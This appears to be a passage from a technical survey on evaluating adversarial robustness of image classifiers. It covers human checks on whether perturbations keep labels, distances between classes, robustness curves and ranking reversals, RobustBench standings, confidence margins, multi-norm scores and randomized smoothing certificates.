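The MNIST limits of 0.3 and 0.4 are about 10 and 13 times the 8/255, or 0.03, used for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that even the CIFAR-10 limit doesn't always keep the label. They trained a network with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% measured robust accuracy, then a record. AutoAttack made it fail on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images.

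Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled the attacked versions of those 2,629 images and rated their confidence as low or high. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not.

In 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, the network and most human raters chose the same wrong class. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive because they clearly show an object of another class. One of them started as a horse and ended up looking like a dog. The other invalid images were ambiguous, with no clear object. Robust accuracy counts the network's mistakes on both kinds of image as errors, even though people would make them too, so it understates robustness.

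The study led to two new figures. If people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. And if the 727 invalid images are dropped, the network's score rises from 73.71% to

7,371 ÷ (10,000 − 727) = 79.49%.

The 90.46% is close to a separate forecast in the same paper. Extrapolating from more than 200 training runs, Bartoldson and colleagues predict that measured robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power. The match is suggestive but could be a coincidence. The images shown to people were made to fool one network rather than people, and a different network would have produced different images.

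A more serious weakness of the corrected score, 79.49%, is that the raters checked only images that the network got wrong, so removing the invalid ones could only raise the score. Some of the 7,371 images that the network got right may also be invalid, because people would no longer give them the original label. If people rejected 28% of these images, the same rate as for the ones it got wrong, removing the invalid images from both groups would bring the score back to 73.71%.

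Dropping an image is also too generous in a worst-case test, because AutoAttack's version of a photograph may be invalid while another change within 8/255 fools the network and leaves the object recognisable. Suppose the attacker may use only changes that keep the label, and AutoAttack missed no errors on the 7,371 successes. Robust accuracy is still 73.71% if each of the 727 photographs has a change that keeps the label and fools the network. If none has, all 727 count as successes and robust accuracy is 80.98%.

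Bartoldson and colleagues also propose removing the 727 images from the benchmark, but this could make comparisons between models unfair because every image on the list comes from an attack that fooled their own network. If a rival model also scored 73.71% but withstood the attack on 300 of those images, its corrected score would be 7,071 ÷ 9,273 = 76.25%, more than 3 points below their network's, even though the two were tied before the correction. A fair comparison would need a separate check of the attacked images for each model.

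The raters are a smaller concern. There were only three, they worked on the project, and they knew the images had been altered. They also made mistakes on unaltered photographs. The 2,629 failures include about 632 the network got wrong without an attack (100 − 93.68 = 6.32%), and some of these may have been unclear from the start. The validity rule is lenient, since one confident person is enough to keep an image. If four raters guessed at random among ten categories, at least two would be right only about 5% of the time. A larger panel might move the 727 up or down, but it is unlikely to remove the problem entirely.

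Invalid images can also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looked partly like a dog after the weaker attack used during training. Training a network to call such an image a horse teaches it to ignore real evidence of a dog.

### Distances between stored images

Yet the usual ε looks very safe when compared with the distances between images of different classes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) calculated these ℓ∞ distances for four image collections, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into broader ones.

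| Collection | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | ε considered typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The figures leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, such as three of the 73,257 SVHN training examples. In every dataset, the smallest distance between differently labelled images is more than twice ε, so the sets of allowed perturbed images around them don't overlap.

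Yang and colleagues prove that if images of different classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly robust to changes smaller than r. It picks the class with the nearest member. As in Hagai and Weiss's guarantee for 1-NN, this works because a change smaller than r cannot bring an image nearer to another class than to its original one. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, or about 27/255.

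This seems to contradict the human studies, but the two kinds of study measure different distances. Yang and colleagues measured the distance from x to the nearest *stored* image with another label. ε*(x) is the distance to the nearest *possible* image that people would give another label. Stored images are only a few of the possible ones, so

ε*(x) ≤ distance from x to the nearest stored image with another label.

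The separation thus gives an upper bound on the safe perturbation size, but a tester needs a lower bound. In the earlier case of two stored examples at −0.3 and 0.1 with a true border at 0, half the separation is 0.2, but moving the example at 0.1 by just over 0.1 can change its label.

MNIST shows the same gap with real data. Half of 0.737 is about 0.37, so the separation argument allows ε = 0.3. At that size, people relabelled 21% of the program's digits and 26% of the hand-made ones. A classifier perfectly robust at 0.3 would misclassify all of those digits.

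The same may apply to CIFAR-10 at 27/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof would keep the original labels for those images and get a perfect score for doing so.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only existing images, not everything the data distribution could produce. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) also notes that separation shows only whether a sample of another class lies within a given radius. The distances support Yang and colleagues' main claim, that stored labels at these perturbation sizes don't force a trade-off between accuracy and robust accuracy. But they don't show whether a person would agree with the robust classifier. A better distance would help only if it tracked human labels, and one that did so perfectly would be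 as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

### The choice of attacked model

Whether a perturbation changes people's answers depends heavily on how the tester finds it. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered ImageNet photographs by up to 30 in ℓ2 norm and showed them to people for a fifth of a second. Each photograph has 150,528 values, so a change of 30 spread evenly moves each value by about 20 steps out of 255. An ℓ2 distance of 30 is well below the usual distance between two natural photographs.

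Random changes of this size don't affect how people categorize images, and changes designed to fool an ordinary network hardly affect it. But when Gaziv and colleagues designed the changes using a network trained to resist attacks, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. When the changes were aimed at a new category chosen in advance, people picked that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

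The large gaps between natural photographs therefore contain images of other categories, and attacks on robust networks are good at finding them. A validity check that used attacks on an ordinary network would find almost none, making ε look safe when it isn't. Checking validity also becomes more important as models improve, because attacks on better models are more likely to change what people see.

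These results don't show that the usual limits for large photographs are too high. The changes that misled people most came from a network trained against changes of size 3, a tenth of the 30 used in the experiment. Changes also had to be roughly twice as large to mislead people as often as a comparable network was misled.

### Checks since 2025

At 8/255, the newer evidence for photographs is mostly anecdotal. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes attacks on a defence that Fort had co-developed. One attack changed the network's answer from "house" to "road", and another changed it from "sea" to "mountain". A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of categories, mostly agreed with the new answers. The demonstration used two images selected by someone with an interest in the result, so it is weak evidence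 of how common such cases are.

Fort's note mainly concerns an attack that exceeded its stated limit. Another team had reported that the defence had almost no robustness at 8/255. Their program ran for up to 20 rounds and allowed each round to change the previous round's image, not the original, by up to 8/255, so the total change could reach 160/255. The team confirmed the mistake. With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 categories.

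Researchers have run larger and more careful studies on slightly different questions. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four ImageNet networks trained to resist changes of 4/255. For each pair, they searched an image generator's outputs for pictures that the two networks confidently labelled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 of these pictures, with ten people judging each picture.

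On pictures designed around a given network, that network's answers matched people's 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. The majority vote of the other raters predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks matched them only about 50% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that they had not used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust networks agreed with people no more often than the others did.

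This shows that a robust network is a poor substitute for human raters. It doesn't test whether 4/255 is safe, because the pictures didn't have to lie within ε of any photograph. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) uses a network in place of human raters because hand-labelling altered images during training would cost too much. Its method uses strong attacks on the network during training to produce images whose label has probably changed, then takes the network's own prediction as the new label. That may be acceptable as a training aid, but a tester who did the same would be judging the model's answers by the model's own predictions.

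Human checks have become part of some newer benchmarks, with reassuring results:

- *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covered photographs from ten distinct classes with geometric patterns. Six people still scored above 93% at every difficulty level, on 25 images per level.
- *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, had three people check 200 items for each kind of alteration. The correct answer survived adversarial noise in 99.5% of cases.
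- *EST-PRM* (2026) tests models that grade mathematical reasoning. Three people checked 500 altered solutions, and the invalid ones were removed before scoring, which left 4,687 of 5,000.

None of this work tests a norm limit such as 8/255 against attacks on strongly robust image classifiers, where perturbations within the limit are most likely to change the label. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a framework for human evaluation of adversarial images with no norm limit. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked people whether bird photographs had been altered, using perturbation sizes of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. This measures whether people can see the change, but a visible change can leave the label unchanged.

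A theoretical alternative is to keep ε and exclude the changes that alter the label. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, work this out for linear classifiers. Their attacker may move an input only parallel to the true border, so the true labeller's score can't change. For ℓ2 changes, normally distributed inputs and labels without noise, they show that

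consistent robust error at ε = ordinary robust error at ρε,

where ρ is the sine of the angle between the model's weights and the true weights. With an angle of 30°, ρ is 0.5, so the error at ε = 0.2 is the ordinary robust error at 0.1. For a perfect classifier, ρ is 0 and there are no errors at any ε, so the measure has attainability.

Requiring perturbations to run parallel to the border excludes some that would keep the label. The error from label-keeping perturbations is therefore at least the consistent robust error and at most the ordinary robust error. If these two bounds are close, the choice of ε matters little. Computing consistent robust error requires the true weights, which nobody has for photographs. Like other measures that exclude label-changing perturbations, it also can't detect excessive invariance.

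### Running a check

The studies suggest how to test a proposed ε:

- Draw test images at random, and include those on which the model survives the attack. Otherwise the check can only raise the model's score.
- Attack several strongly robust models, because attacks on ordinary ones rarely affect people.
- Also alter images directly towards other classes, as Tramèr and colleagues did. An attack on a model looks for a change in the model's answer, so it won't find the cases where people change their minds and the model doesn't.
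- Measure the final change from the original image, to catch errors like the one that Fort found.
- Use raters from outside the project, mix in unaltered images, and let raters answer that they see no clear object.

The result is a lower bound on m that a tester can publish next to the robust accuracy. How convincing a low figure is depends on how thorough the search was. If raters relabel none of 300 altered images, the true rate for that kind of alteration is probably below 1%, but a better search method might still find more label changes.

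One ε for a whole collection will suit some images better than others. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a small ℓ2 change is enough to cover a small object, so the safe perturbation size is much smaller for a photograph of a distant bird than for a close-up. A tester can lower ε for all images or set it separately for each one, as with the regions bounded by differently labelled examples. Separate limits would have to come from human judgements, which take a lot of work to collect.

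Current evidence casts doubt on small differences between models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A lead under the original-label rule is certain to hold under the true-label rule only if it exceeds 2m. That threshold is 14.5 points if m counts all 727 invalid images (7.3% of the test set), or 5.7 points if it counts only the roughly 284 deceptive ones. The leaderboard's best model leads Bartoldson and colleagues' network by 1.6 points. That lead may well be real, since two models are unlikely to be misjudged by the full m in opposite directions, but it can't be confirmed from robust accuracy at 8/255.

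## Comparing models at one perturbation size or at many

A validity check can show that some perturbation sizes are too large, but it doesn't determine which smaller size to use, and that choice can change which of two models ranks higher. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed plotting robust error against perturbation size ε, as a robustness curve, instead of reporting it at a single size. If the curve shows robust accuracy instead of error, it starts at clean accuracy and never rises as ε grows.

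They also define a margin curve, which plots stability against ε in the same way and therefore gives a constant classifier a perfect result.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) prove in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that which of two models is more robust can change any number of times as the perturbation size grows. For any two finite sets of perturbation sizes with no size in common, there exist data and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every size in one set, and the second is more robust at every size in the other.

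The construction places two classifiers on a number line, with A's border at −10 and B's at 10. Both answer "negative" to the left of their border and "positive" to the right. All negative inputs lie left of −10 and all positive inputs lie right of 10, so both classifiers make no errors without an attack. An attacker can fool A by pushing a nearby negative input across −10, but would have to move a positive input by more than 20. At perturbation sizes up to 20, A's curve therefore depends only on the negative inputs and B's only on the positive ones, so each curve can be shaped separately.

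With only seven inputs, model A can be better at perturbation sizes 1 and 3 while model B is better at sizes 2 and 4. Two negative inputs lie 1.5 from A's border and two more lie 3.5 from it. One positive input lies 0.5 from B's border and two more lie 2.5 from it.

| ε | Inputs on which A fails | Inputs on which B fails | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 | A |
| 2 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 | B |
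| 3 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 | A |
| 4 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | B |

### Reversals on trained networks

Artificial data can produce any pattern, so it matters more whether the ranking of trained networks changes across the perturbation sizes that people use. Risse and colleagues compared five small CIFAR-10 networks that differed in their training. KW minimizes a provable upper bound on the network's error. MMR+AT combines adversarial training with a term that pushes the decision boundaries away from the training images, and MMR-UNIV pushes them away under two norms at once. The table gives robust errors under an ℓ∞ gradient attack, so lower is better.

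| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| KW | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| MMR+AT | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| MMR-UNIV | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training is the best method at 1/255, third of the four robust methods at 4/255 and last at 8/255. At 8/255 it trails the third-placed method by one point, which could be chance, but it trails KW by 19 points, which is not. All three sizes are within the range commonly used in CIFAR-10 papers, so a researcher could have picked a size that favoured adversarial training or one that favoured KW without anyone objecting.

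Few papers at the time reported results at enough perturbation sizes to reveal the reversal. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results at one perturbation size, five at a few sizes, and only five at many. Three of those last five studied randomised smoothing, a method that produces a radius for each input anyway.

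Those networks are tiny by current standards, but in 2026 Scionis and colleagues also found reversals among 30 newer defences. Under ℓ2, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking as ε varied. At the standard ℓ2 size of 0.5, one model had a robust accuracy of about 71% and another about 59%, yet the second was ahead at larger sizes. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places, but Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair swap at sizes above the standard one. Most ℓ∞ reversals therefore seem to happen at smaller sizes, where clean accuracy still has a large influence.

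*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, which also evaluated models with curves, found that the models' relative robustness can change from one attack configuration to another.

A curve can also reveal, though not prevent, overfitting to one perturbation size during training. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for MMR+AT networks trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Both curves bend near 0.1, possibly because training moved the decision boundaries just past 0.1 from many images but no further. Suppose a network has 90% robust accuracy at 0.1 but only 45% at 0.12. If we compare models only at 0.1, it ties with a network that still has 90% at 0.12.

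### Choosing between two curves

Curves of robust accuracy against perturbation size are enough to compare two models if one model's accuracy is at least as high as the other's at every size that matters. Its average accuracy over those sizes will then also be at least as high, whatever weights are used.

Nobody can test every size separately, but monotonicity helps to fill the gaps. Between two tested sizes ε₁ < ε₂, A's robust accuracy is at least RA_A(ε₂) and B's is at most RA_B(ε₁). So A leads throughout the gap if

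RA_A(ε₂) ≥ RA_B(ε₁).

If B has 50% at 4/255 and A has 52% at 5/255, A is ahead at every size in between. The sizes in the table above are too far apart for this rule to apply. KW beats adversarial training at both 4/255 and 8/255, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 27%, below the 32% of adversarial training at 4/255, so KW may not be ahead at every size in between. Attacks that look for the smallest harmful change to each image can estimate the whole curve in one run, because they estimate r(x) for every image.

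Comparing whole curves can also save work. Scionis and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 model with 4,000 queries per image and found that its whole ℓ∞ curve was below that of another model, which they had attacked with 12,000. More queries can only lower a measured curve, so they rejected the first model using a third of the queries. That conclusion depends on their attacks, since the second model's true curve may also be lower than its measured one.

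When the curves cross, the choice of model depends on how people will use it. The range of sizes should stop at the largest change that the attacker could plausibly make without altering the true label, and that limit differs a lot between data sets. Risse and colleagues calculated the smallest ℓ∞ distance between differently labelled images, which was 0.88 in their MNIST sample and 0.07 for German traffic signs. They conclude that robustness at 0.3 is reasonable to expect on MNIST but impossible on the traffic signs. As in the earlier two-point example, the conflict for the traffic signs already starts at half the smallest distance, or about 9/255. Robustness at 0.3 is also doubtful as a goal for MNIST, because people gave a different label to about a quarter of the digits after changes of that size.

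Within the chosen range, it matters how far ahead a model is, not only which model is ahead. KW is 5 points worse than adversarial training at 1/255, but 11 points better at 4/255 and 19 points better at 8/255. A user who doesn't know how large the attacks will be would risk little by choosing KW, but adversarial training is the better choice for someone who is sure that attackers can't exceed 1/255.

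The range should usually include zero, because most inputs in ordinary use come from people who aren't attacking anything. If attackers alter a share q of the inputs, each by up to ε, the model's overall accuracy is

(1 − q) × RA(0) + q × RA(ε).

Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255. Another model on the RobustBench leaderboard has 95.23% and 68.06%, so their accuracy curves cross somewhere below 8/255. The second model is 5.65 points less accurate on attacked inputs and 1.55 points more accurate on the rest, so it is more accurate overall when q, the share of inputs attacked, is below 1.55 ÷ (1.55 + 5.65), or about 22%.

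An undefended model can also score higher by the same calculation. Bunzel's comparison of defended and ordinary models lists 99.5% as the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Even if the model with that accuracy fails on every attacked image, it scores higher than Bartoldson and colleagues' network as long as attackers alter fewer than about 7% of the inputs. However, this calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. In malware detection, one successful attack can do more harm than many ordinary mistakes, so a defended model is worth having even when attackers alter a much smaller share of the inputs.

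Papers on robust models rarely report the figures needed for this calculation. Bunzel found that the defended CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench's ℓ∞ track were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than undefended networks of the same or similar design. Bunzel recommends reporting this gap as standard practice.

### Success rates that leave out wrong answers

Because attack success rate leaves out inputs that the model got wrong from the start, it can favour the less robust of two models, as an earlier example showed. Its formula is

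success rate = (RA(0) − RA(ε)) ÷ RA(0).

Suppose one model has 95% clean and 57% robust accuracy, and another has 70% and 49%. The attack's success rate is 38 ÷ 95 = 40% against the first and 21 ÷ 70 = 30% against the second, so the second model looks better by this measure.

Dividing by all the images makes the gap look even bigger, because the attack then succeeds on 38% of images against the first model and 21% against the second. The measure is still misleading because it doesn't count initial errors as failures. If we count them, the first model fails on 43% of images and the second on 51%.

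Against a constant classifier, the success rate is 0%, the best possible result.

Real models show the same effect. One small network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, designed to make proofs about it easy, has 44.73% clean accuracy and 32.64% robust accuracy, and the attack success rate against it is 27.0%. The success rate against the model with 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy is 28.5%. By this measure the small network is slightly more robust, even though it classifies fewer than half as many images correctly under attack.

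Readers can also misread an attack's success rate by subtracting it from 100% to get robust accuracy. In a worked example in the software's documentation, Croce and colleagues attack 50 images, of which the model gets 46 right before the attack. The first attack changes 19 of those 46 answers, a success rate of 41%. This leaves 27 correct answers, so robust accuracy is 27 ÷ 50 = 54%, not the 59% that subtraction gives. Success rates are useful for comparing two attacks on one model, because both attacks start from the same correctly classified images. A paper that uses success rates to compare models should also give clean accuracy, so that readers can calculate robust accuracy from the formula.

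### RobustBench's rules and current standings

RobustBench avoids this trap by publishing clean and robust accuracy side by side, with initial errors counted as failures. It fixes one perturbation size per track: 8/255 under ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues accept a defence only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero, so a gradient attack has something to follow.
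- It involves no randomness, so the same image always gets the same answer.
- It doesn't run an optimisation loop while classifying an image.

Their reason is that defences that break these rules, apart from those with provable guarantees, often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

RobustBench scores every model under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. If an adaptive attack lowers a model's score, the lower figure becomes the model's "best known" robust accuracy, which RobustBench uses for its ranking.

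The top model on CIFAR-10 differs between the two columns. Bunzel calls MeanSparse the most robust model because of its AutoAttack score of 75.28%. MeanSparse adds a component to Bartoldson and colleagues' finished network, which scores 73.71%, so the component appears to add 1.6 points. But an attack adapted to the component reduces the score to 73.10%, which puts MeanSparse second, behind the network it is built on. Another model, which contains a neural differential equation, would rank fifth by its AutoAttack score of 71.28%, but it ranks sixteenth because an adaptive evaluation reduced its score to 64.20%.

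The standings below for the CIFAR ℓ∞ tracks are from April 2026. Those for the other two tracks come from the project's list of models, last updated in March 2025.

| Track | Leader's clean accuracy | Leader's robust accuracy | Runner-up's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 42.25% |
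| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 59.56% |

On CIFAR-100, the order of the top two models also depends on which column is used to rank them, because a MeanSparse model has the higher AutoAttack score, 44.78%. On ImageNet, the top model is MIMIR, a version of the large image network Swin-L, and the second is another Swin-L from a different team.

The RobustBench leaderboard has changed little recently. In July 2026, when Bunzel studied all 186 defended models on its four tracks, the newest model on the main CIFAR-10 track dated from 2024. The leaderboard is also incomplete. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which it doesn't include, reports 71.0% ℓ∞ robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, for a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. That is more than 11 points above the leader on RobustBench's list.

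### Sampling error and paired comparisons

All four leads in the table are small enough to raise the question of chance. If the test images are a random sample of n from the photographs that matter, and a share p of them survive, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

For p = 73.71%, the margin is ±0.9 points with the full 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and ±2.7 points with 1,000, the number that Scionis and colleagues used. RobustBench's ImageNet evaluation uses 5,000 images, so the top model's margin is ±1.4 points. Very small samples are almost useless for ranking. In the documentation's 50-image example, a model's final robust accuracy was 52%, compared with 59.53% on the full test set. That gap is well within the margin for 50 images, which is about ±14 points.

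These margins of error apply to estimates for new photographs. A comparison on the fixed set of 10,000 test images has no sampling error, so the model with the higher count withstood the attack on more of those images.

Two models tested on the same images share much of their sampling error, because a sample with unusually easy images raises both scores. Reznik and colleagues scored a set of robust ImageNet models on 1,000 images. Eleven of them also appear in RobustBench's list. All eleven scored higher on the 1,000 images than in the list, by between 0.5 and 2 points (1.3 on average), and their order stayed almost the same. The sample was probably a little easier, although differences in software may also have contributed.

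A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking only at images on which the models disagree. Let b be the number that A survives and B doesn't, and c the number that B survives and A doesn't. The difference in robust accuracy is (b − c) ÷ n, and its 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(b + c) ÷ n

when the difference is small. Images on which both models succeed, or both fail, drop out.

On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues' network leads MeanSparse by 0.61 points, or 61 images. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, the margin of error on the difference is about ±1.2 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. In a paired comparison, the margin depends on how many images the models disagree on. If they disagree on 301 images, split 181 to 120, the margin is ±0.34 points and the lead is convincing. If they disagree on 1,501, split 781 to 720, the margin is ±0.76 points,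 which is larger than the lead. The lead stops being convincing at about 970 disagreements. Since one network is a modified copy of the other, the real number may well be lower, but readers can't work it out from the two published percentages. They could check if researchers published the result for each image, or just the number of images that each model alone classifies correctly.

The 0.12-point lead on ImageNet is only six images out of 5,000. Even if the two models disagreed on just eight images, a split of seven to one or wider would occur by chance 7% of the time. Two separately trained networks almost certainly disagree on far more than eight, which makes a six-image lead even more likely to occur by chance, so the models are effectively tied.

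More test images reduce sampling error but not the error from a weak attack. The adaptive attack lowered MeanSparse's score by 2.2 points on the same 10,000 images, more than twice the sampling margin. A confidence interval around an AutoAttack score would not have accounted for this drop.

### Scores under several norms

A model can also be robust under one norm and fragile under another. Scionis and colleagues tested their models under ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ0 and a fourth norm, ℓ1, which adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes. An ℓ1 limit of 12 lets an attacker switch twelve colour values from 0 to 1, or spread the same total over more values. The table gives robust accuracy measured on 1,000 images for five of their CIFAR-10 models, with the average and lowest of each model's three scores. The first two models are ResNet-18 networks from the same paper.

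| Trained against | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (ResNet-18) | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% | 42.4% | 4.4% |
| ℓ2 (ResNet-18) | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% | 54.9% | 43.6% |
| ℓ∞ (stronger model) | 9.5% | 70.1% | 67.9% | 49.2% | 9.5% |
| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% | 49.9% | 35.7% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% | 45.1% | 36.0% |

The stronger ℓ∞ model and the ℓ1 model have almost the same average, but an attacker using ℓ1 changes can defeat the ℓ∞ model on nine images out of ten. This weakness shows in the model's lowest score but not in its average. Training against all three norms didn't give the best result by either measure, though the models differ in more than their training norm. The most lopsided model in the study was trained against ℓ0 changes. It was the best of the 20 under ℓ0 but had 0% robust accuracy under ℓ∞. RobustBench has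 no track for ℓ0 or ℓ1, so its rankings can't show whether a model is weak against either kind of change.

If the attacker can choose the norm separately for each image, the right score is the share of images the model classifies correctly despite attacks under *all* the norms. This is ordinary robust accuracy with a larger set of allowed changes, so it still satisfies monotonicity. It can't exceed the lowest score in the row and may be well below that, because different images can fail under different norms. For example, the ℓ2-trained model scores 43.6% under ℓ1 and 44.0% under ℓ∞, but the images it gets right under one norm could all be ones it gets wrong under the other. A tester therefore needs the result for each image to calculate the combined score.

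Göpfert and colleagues point out that robustness under ℓ∞ at some ε implies robustness under ℓ2 at the same ε, since an ℓ2 change of size ε can't change any single value by more than ε. An ℓ∞ score is still not enough on its own, because the sizes typically used for the two norms are very different. Robustness at 8/255 under ℓ∞ only guarantees robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 0.031, about a sixteenth of the standard 0.5.

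For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches the curve. With the weights (3, −4) from the earlier example, r(x) is the score divided by 7 under ℓ∞ and by 5 under ℓ2, so every ℓ2 distance is 1.4 times the ℓ∞ distance. For curved borders, the curve's shape can also change. Göpfert and colleagues place points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola, so the ℓ2 error jumps from 0 to 100% at ε = 1, while the ℓ∞ error rises in steps.

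The robustness ranking of two linear classifiers can still reverse between norms, because each classifier's curve stretches by its own factor. For the classifier with weights (3, −4), the input (0.6, 0.25) has minimal distances of 0.2 under ℓ∞ and 0.28 under ℓ2. A second classifier that uses only the first value, with its border at 0.36, has a minimal distance of 0.24 under both. On this input, it is more robust than the first classifier under ℓ∞ and less robust under ℓ2. Risse and colleagues observed the same kind of reversal between two of their CIFAR-10 networks. The network trained with MMR+AT against ℓ2 changes was more robust at 2/255 under ℓ∞, while the one trained with MMR-UNIV was more robust at 0.1 under ℓ2.

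## Averaging over distances, certified radii or random perturbations

An average avoids choosing a single perturbation size, but it lets good results on some inputs make up for failures on others. Suppose half of model A's test inputs have a minimal adversarial distance of 10 and the other half have a distance of 0 because A misclassifies them without an attack. All of model B's inputs have a distance of 4. The mean minimal distance is 5 for A and 4 for B, so A looks more robust. At ε = 1, however, A's robust accuracy is 50% and B's is 100%.

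The mean equals the area under the robustness curve, so it respects order agreement, but here the curves cross. A trails by 50 points at every size below 4 and leads by 50 points from 4 to 10, so its mean is higher because the second range is wider. If changes larger than 4 can alter the true label, A's whole advantage comes from sizes at which the original label may no longer be correct.

Measuring the distances with attacks makes their mean harder to interpret. The distance an attack finds is an upper bound on r(x), so a weak attack raises the mean. An attack may also find no adversarial example for some inputs, which leaves no distance to average. The model may be most robust on those inputs, so if they are left out, withstanding the attack completely could lower the model's score.

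### Medians and caps

The median distance is the perturbation size at which robust accuracy falls to 50%. A few huge distances can't distort it, and it stays finite even if some distances are infinite. But it doesn't depend on the rest of the curve. For model A, any value between 0 and 10 is a median. If 51 of A's 100 inputs were at distance 10, its median would be 10 compared with B's 4, a larger lead than A has under the mean. If only 49 were at distance 10, A's median would be 0, so a change in two inputs out of a hundred can reverse the ranking.

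A cap works better. The tester chooses a largest size E, replaces each distance above E with E, and divides the average by E:

capped score = mean of min(r(x), E) ÷ E.

This is the average robust accuracy over all sizes from 0 to E. At E = 1, A scores 50% and B scores 100%. A scores higher than B only if E is more than 8, because A's capped mean is half of E and B's is never more than 4. If the attack finds no adversarial example within E for an input, that input counts as E, so the tester doesn't have to leave it out.

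The capped score depends on the choice of E, but it meets all the requirements listed earlier as long as no change within E alters a true label. Models with different clean accuracies can still get the same score. If half of a model's inputs have distance 0 and the rest have distances beyond E, it scores 50% and its clean accuracy is 50%. A model whose inputs all have distance E/2 also scores 50%, but its clean accuracy is 100%. Publishing clean accuracy next to the capped score reveals this difference.

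### How randomized smoothing produces a radius

A certificate gives a distance that doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. For large networks, most certified distances come from randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put into its standard form. The method replaces a network with a majority vote of the same network over many noisy copies of the input. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. To certify one image, a program takes these steps:

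1. It runs the network on 100 noisy copies and notes the most common answer.
2. It runs the network on 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how many get that answer.
3. From the count, it calculates p, a cautious estimate of the true share of noisy copies that get the answer. The true share is below p with a probability of at most 0.1%.
4. If p is more than ½, it certifies the answer within the ℓ2 radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

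Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

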